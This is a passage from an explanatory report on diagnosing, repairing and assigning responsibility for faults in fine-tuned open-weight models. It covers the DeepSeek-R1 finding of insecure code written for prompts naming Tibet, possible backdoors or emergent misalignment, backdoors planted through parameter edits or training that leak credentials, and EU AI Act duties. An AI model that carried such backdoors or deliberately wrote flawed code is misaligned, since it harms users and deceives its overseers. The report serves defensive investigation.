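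The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It corresponds to 68 vulnerable answers out of 250. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, and the answers are independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. Comparing 120 versions with the plain prompt would therefore produce three or four such differences on average, even if the details had no effect. CrowdStrike reports significant effects for several modifiers, including mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong. Each of these could appear in several versions, so the combined evidence may be much stronger, but CrowdStrike reports neither the combined rates nor a correction for the number of comparisons.

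The grader is a smaller worry. It agreed with one person's labels on 91% of a sample of 85 answers. If its errors were equally common on secure and vulnerable code, they couldn't have created the gap, because correcting for them gives rates of about 12% and 22%, which are slightly further apart than the measured ones. But the grader could have created the gap if the word "Tibet" in a program's comments affected its verdicts. Hiding such words before grading would rule this out.

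If the effect is real, deliberate sabotage explains the trigger better than the output. Khilar's test backdoors worked nearly every time, whereas about 73% of R1's answers to the Tibet prompt were not vulnerable. The flaws also varied, and one program contained invalid code that wouldn't run, which would be of little use to a spy. CrowdStrike itself thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code.

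It suggests emergent misalignment instead. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to do so may have taught it to associate certain groups with negative qualities, which then affected its code. The poor code could also be a weaker form of the refusals, if training made the model less likely to help these groups and it sometimes did the work badly instead of declining. Or the model could have learned the association from pretraining text, before any political training. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) presents the finding as political obedience, which describes the refusals better than the faulty code.

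CrowdStrike found the same bias, often in a more extreme form, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. The Llama model probably picked up the bias from those answers. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) cites work in which political censorship spread through distillation even after researchers had removed the examples that obviously displayed it. But a deliberate bias and an accidental one could spread in the same way, so the distilled model doesn't help to show whether the bias was deliberate.

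Each explanation predicts something that an investigator could check:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Deliberate training | Training examples with vulnerable code for the named groups and secure code for everyone else |
| Side effect of political training | The gap disappears after retraining without the political material but with the same coding data |
| Weak form of refusal | Suppressing refusal in the model's activations makes the code more secure |
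| Association from pretraining | The gap already exists in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model from which DeepSeek made R1 |
| Reaction to any unusual detail | Politically neutral places, such as Bhutan, have the same effect |
| Chance or grading errors | The gap disappears on new tasks when the grader can't see the group names |

Outsiders could run the last four tests, because DeepSeek has published the weights of both models. They could only approximate the retraining test, for example by fine-tuning an unrelated model on political material that contains no code and measuring the security of the programs it writes. Any evidence of deliberate training would be in data that DeepSeek has not released. Even if suspicious examples turned up there, it would take DeepSeek's records to establish whether somebody wrote them for this purpose or collected them unknowingly.

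## Repairing the model, warning other users and keeping records

The appliance firm can start repairing its model before it knows the full cause of the unsafe advice, but its findings so far determine which repairs are worth making. After each repair, it needs to run a regression test, a fixed set of tests that shows whether a change has broken something that used to work.

### Four repairs, from cheapest to most expensive

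| Repair | Finding that justifies it | Regression test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the answers | A confirmed fault, whatever its cause | Dangerous and ordinary questions, sent through the whole service |
| Weaken or remove the adapter | The parent does much better, and scaling the adapter down lowers the rate | Product knowledge, tone and the parent's own faults |
| Correct the transcripts and retrain | Changing particular transcripts lowers the rate more than changing random ones | New prompts, over several training runs |
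| Change the parent | The parent has the fault itself, a swap removes it, or the firm suspects a backdoor | Everything, as for a new model |

A filter is a separate program that reads each answer and blocks the unsafe ones. Suppose a model answers 50,000 repair questions a month and 12% of its answers are unsafe. A filter that catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly blocks 2% of safe ones would let through 600 of the 6,000 unsafe answers and block 880 of the 44,000 safe ones. The filter should also read the customer's question, because an answer like "yes, that's fine" is unsafe only in reply to certain questions.

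In *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, Scovetta (2026) announced joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA that supports starting with a filter. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the guidance recommends controls that a firm can update quickly, such as input filters, output moderation and human oversight, because retraining may lag behind new threats. But a filter protects only the service it is part of, so if the firm gives the weights to a subsidiary, the subsidiary will have the faulty model without the filter.

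If the firm kept its adapter as a separate file, it can also reduce the adapter's strength. The weights become $W + \alpha sBA$, where $\alpha = 1$ is full strength and $\alpha = 0$ restores the parent, which gives unsafe answers 2% of the time. The firm could test five settings in a day without any training. At half strength, the unsafe advice might fall to 4% while the model still answers most product questions correctly, or the model might lose its product knowledge first. If the firm merged the adapter and then quantized the result, subtracting the parent no longer recovers the adapter exactly, so the firm needs the files it saved before quantizing.

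Retraining makes sense once the firm has evidence that particular transcripts contributed to the behaviour. Rewriting the answers in those transcripts is usually better than deleting the transcripts, because a model retrained without its transcripts about heaters may revert to whatever the parent model learned about heaters. The firm should test the repaired model on new prompts, not on the ones it used to select the transcripts.

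The firm also has to train more than once. If the rate varies between runs with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2 percentage points, the number of runs needed on each side to detect a fall of $\delta$ points with 80% power is about

$$k = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

This gives 1.3 for a fall from 12% to 5%, so two or three runs are enough, but it gives 16 for a fall from 5% to 3%. The variation would probably be smaller at such low rates, but a firm that has already removed most of the fault may still find the rest too expensive to measure.

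Changing the parent takes the most work, because the firm has to repeat the fine-tuning and all the testing, and the old adapter won't fit a model with a different architecture. The new parent also has its own tendencies, including some that appear only after fine-tuning. It may also be derived from an earlier model. Cisco compared models by their weights and behaviour, and found that traces of an earlier model remained detectable after another publisher had trained it further and released it under a different family name. The firm should therefore run the lineage tests on a candidate before retraining it.

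### Why a corrected parent leaves its derivatives unchanged

If the parent model's developer fixes the fault and publishes new weights, the appliance firm's model doesn't change, because it contains a copy of the old weights. A software project can often rebuild with a patched package, but rebuilding the firm's model means fine-tuning again from the new weights.

There is a tempting shortcut. The firm could subtract the old parent from the new one and add the difference to its own model:

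$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} + \left(W_{\text{new parent}} - W_{\text{old parent}}\right).$$

This takes minutes, but the correction can have a different effect on the firm's model than on the parent. Take a model whose output is the product of two weights. The old parent has weights 2 and 1, so its output is 2, and the developer wants it to be 1. The firm has fine-tuned the second weight to 3, which gives the output it wants, 6. The developer could halve either weight:

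| Developer's correction | Parent's output | Firm's output after adding the correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 |
| First weight from 2 to 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Second weight from 1 to 0.5 | 1 | 5 |

Both corrections work equally well in the parent, so the developer would have no reason to prefer one. In the firm's model, one lowers the output by 3 and the other by only 1. Adding the old adapter to the new parent gives the same sum, so it carries the same risk.

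Fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safety protections without affecting its performance on tasks, according to Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance reported by Help Net Security. A regression test made up only of support questions would miss this. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) describes a set of tools, released that December, for measuring both a model's weaknesses and the effects of a repair. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which uses the same classification of risks, tests both harmful and legitimate requests, so it can also expose a repair that makes a model refuse too much.

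Many derivatives will never get a correction. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, and the developer often doesn't know who has them. Fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face have a tag naming their parent, so tags would connect fewer than 9% of second-generation derivatives to the original model, assuming each model's chance of having a tag is independent of whether its parent has one. A warning on the model's page probably won't reach a firm that downloaded the model last year.

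### Reporting the fault upstream

The most useful report to a developer describes a fault in the unmodified parent, because the developer can reproduce it without the firm's model. A developer can do very little with a message such as "your model gives dangerous advice". The firm might instead write that it ran a specific revision of the parent at temperature 0.7, with the published chat template and no system prompt, and that 20 of 1,000 answers to the attached prompts explained how to disable a safety device. If the answers are independent, the margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points either way. The report should also include the file hashes, the definition of an unsafe answer, the grader's error rates and the results for a comparison model.

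The developer may consider a rate of 2% acceptable. The firm's stronger evidence is the swap experiment, in which fine-tuning another parent model on the same transcripts did much less harm. The developer can't check that result without training data, but the transcripts contain customers' personal details. The firm could write a few thousand artificial transcripts in the same style, confirm that they have the same effect, and send those instead.

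If the firm downloaded a repackaged copy, it should also test the original file. If a fault appears only in the copy, the firm should report it to whoever repackaged the file. A suspected backdoor calls for more discretion, because publishing the trigger would let anyone use it against unrepaired derivatives. The firm could send the trigger privately to the developer and the host, and publish only a list of the affected revisions.

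Vulnerability databases are a poor fit for the heater fault. The CVE programme's 2024 rules define a vulnerability mainly as a weakness that somebody can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. A planted backdoor that leaks passwords could meet this definition even though no line of code is wrong. A model that gives bad repair advice to an honest customer probably doesn't meet it, because there is no attacker. Microsoft similarly separates security vulnerabilities from the risk of harmful content in the severity ratings for its own AI systems.

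AI incident schemes are more open to such reports. The OECD's definition of an incident covers harm that results from the use or malfunction of an AI system and doesn't require a code defect. The OECD has listed the CrowdStrike findings on DeepSeek-R1, which shows that a disputed behaviour of unknown cause can qualify. But an incident entry describes an event and doesn't list the affected weight files, so it can't replace the automatic warnings that developers get about faulty packages.

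A shared vocabulary might make it somewhat easier for the developer of a parent model to notice when several firms report the same type of fault with it. The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance sorts the risks of open-weight models into five categories and 30 specific types, and anyone can propose changes to the list on GitHub.

### Records that would shorten the next investigation

The firm spent much of its investigation reconstructing facts that it could have written down in a few minutes. Different records answer different questions:

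| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes | Two copies are identical | Who made them |
| Signature | Who released the files, and that they haven't changed since | How the model behaves |
| AI bill of materials | What the publisher says went into the model | Whether the list is true and complete |
| Saved checkpoints | When in training the behaviour appeared | Which examples caused it |
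| Seeds, settings and software versions | How to repeat a run, exactly or nearly | Whether another seed would give the same result |
| Data versions and sources | Which examples the model saw, and who supplied them | Which of them mattered |

To sign a model, the publisher hashes every file, lists the hashes and signs the list with a private key. Users recompute the hashes and check the signature with a public certificate. The Open Source Security Foundation has published a common format for this, the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, with contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft and other companies (OpenSSF, 2025). NVIDIA has built signing into its publishing process for all the models it hosts in its own catalogue.

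Signature checks are good at exposing small changes. Help Net Security reports that Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by altering about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Ordinary tests could easily miss such an edit, but verification would fail if somebody made it after the publisher signed the files. The guidance tells firms to establish where a model came from before they test how it behaves: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." It recommends logging the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk.

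A valid signature doesn't make a model safe, though. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to train a backdoor into a Qwen model, which then leaked a project's credentials when the trigger appeared. If ProjectDiscovery had signed and published that model, the signature would have been valid. The appliance firm could also sign its own model today. The signature would confirm that the model came from the firm and hadn't been altered, but the model would still advise customers to bypass the cut-out.

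Developers can also sign descriptions of a model, such as an AI bill of materials, which lists what went into it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) treats model signing as a foundation for tamper-proof records about machine learning models. SPDX 3.0, a standard format for bills of materials, has separate sections for AI models and datasets. The appliance firm's list would name the parent model and its exact revision, the hash of the transcript collection, the training software and the quantized file the firm shipped. If the parent's publisher had signed a similar list, the firm could trace the model back one more generation. Signing would identify who made each list but would not verify that its entries were true.

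Ajibode and colleagues write that AI bills of materials lack large-scale adoption and tool support, and cite work in which the lists were hard to produce because the necessary data was missing. Demand may also be weak. In their survey, 48.8% of the producers who rated the question called disclosure of the base model critical when choosing a model, but only 25.0% of the consumers did. Buyers could change this by making a bill of materials a condition of purchase, and Cisco suggests in *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) that procurement rules could require one together with technical checks. Cisco publishes a tool for such checks, but the suggestion is sensible because an unverified list has the same weakness as a model card.

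According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), enterprises rarely record how they alter models after downloading them. Storage is too inexpensive to justify this. Ten checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 160 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which costs a few dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices, and ten rank-16 adapters need less than 1% of that space. The transcripts take more care, because each should have an identifier, a date and a note of who wrote it, including whether a model did. If a customer asks the firm to delete a conversation, the firm should record which training runs used it, since the firm may never be able to repeat those runs exactly.

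### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns duties by role. The provider of a general-purpose AI model is usually the company that developed it and put it on the market. As a guide, the European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and can generate language, or images or video from text. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

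Under Article 53, these providers must give firms that build the model into their own systems documentation explaining what it can and can't do. The appliance firm may not be entitled to any, because the article exempts models whose weights, architecture and usage information are public and whose licence freely allows use, modification and distribution. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, a category for the most capable or influential models. Providers of exempt models must still publish a summary of their training content. The firm might learn from the summary that the parent was trained on web forums, but couldn't use it to identify the posts about heaters.

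The firm could also become a model provider by modifying the parent. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional cases.

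The appliance firm is nowhere near it. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token. If the parent learned from 15 trillion tokens, and the firm trained on 25 million tokens of transcripts three times over, the totals are

$$C_{\text{parent}} \approx 6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23},$$

$$C_{\text{firm}} \approx 6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (7.5 \times 10^{7}) = 3.6 \times 10^{18}.$$

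The firm would need about 67,000 times as much training to reach a third of the parent's total. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if the firm couldn't find out or estimate that total, it would use a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or a third of $10^{25}$ for a model with systemic risk. The firm would need about 9,000 times as much training to reach the lower of these two figures.

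If the base accounted for a quarter of the total computation behind Cursor's Composer 2, as a Cursor executive said, Cursor's own training used three times as much computation as the base, or nine times the threshold. The threshold applies only to developers other than the original provider. When the original provider trains its own model further, the result legally remains the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

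A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document only its modification, including the added compute and data, unless the model poses systemic risk. In that case, the modifier must meet all the systemic-risk obligations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The original provider can remain responsible for its own part, so both may have to comply.

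Firms below the threshold can still have duties for the system they build around a model. For example, the appliance firm must tell customers that they are talking to an AI. The provider of a high-risk system has much heavier duties, regardless of compute. A firm can become such a provider by using a general-purpose tool to sort job applications, by putting its own brand on somebody else's high-risk system, or by substantially modifying one, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). An ordinary support assistant probably isn't high-risk. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that a 2026 amendment has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

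### Responsibility when the cause is uncertain

The compute threshold has the clear advantage that it can be applied without establishing what caused a behaviour, but it is a poor measure of how much a modification changes behaviour. Training on about 6,000 examples of bad advice can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, and this takes even less compute than the appliance firm used. The underlying test of significant change is broader, but it concerns generality, capabilities and systemic risk, and a model that gives worse advice about heaters may not have changed in any of these respects.

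Another gap arises when several companies modify a model in succession. If five companies each fine-tune it with 10% of the original compute, together they use half the original compute, but none of them becomes a model provider if the Commission applies the threshold to each company separately.

Documentation can also miss the fault if each party describes only its own contribution. Most of the unsafe advice from the appliance firm's model came from the combination of the parent model and the firm's transcripts. The developer could accurately describe its training, and the firm its transcripts, but neither document would mention the unsafe advice, which only a test of the fine-tuned model would reveal.

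The argument for placing responsibility upstream is that only the original developer has the pretraining data and early checkpoints, and that one correction before release protects every later derivative. Developers also seem to test less than they could. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family fulfilled all four evaluation approaches the researchers checked for, and most fulfilled none. The researchers proposed these approaches themselves, so the result doesn't show that anyone broke a rule, but it suggests that downstream firms can't rely on the developer's testing.

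There is also a practical argument for downstream responsibility. As Shivam notes in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, the original developer can't monitor or restrict weights it has released. It also didn't choose the transcripts and couldn't have tested a model that didn't exist yet. Microsoft and NVIDIA lean this way in their guidance, telling firms that run open-weight models to supply controls that the provider of a closed service would otherwise handle. This division of labour suits both companies because they publish open-weight models, but a provider can't enforce safeguards on somebody else's server.

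In cases like the heater fault, it makes more sense to assign responsibility by what each party could have done with reasonable effort. Dividing it by causal shares would be unworkable, because the shares depend on which replacements the experiment used. The developer could have tested its model for dangerous repair advice, published the result and kept a channel open for reports. The firm could have detected the rise by running 100 prompts through both models before release, and only the firm had the finished model to test.
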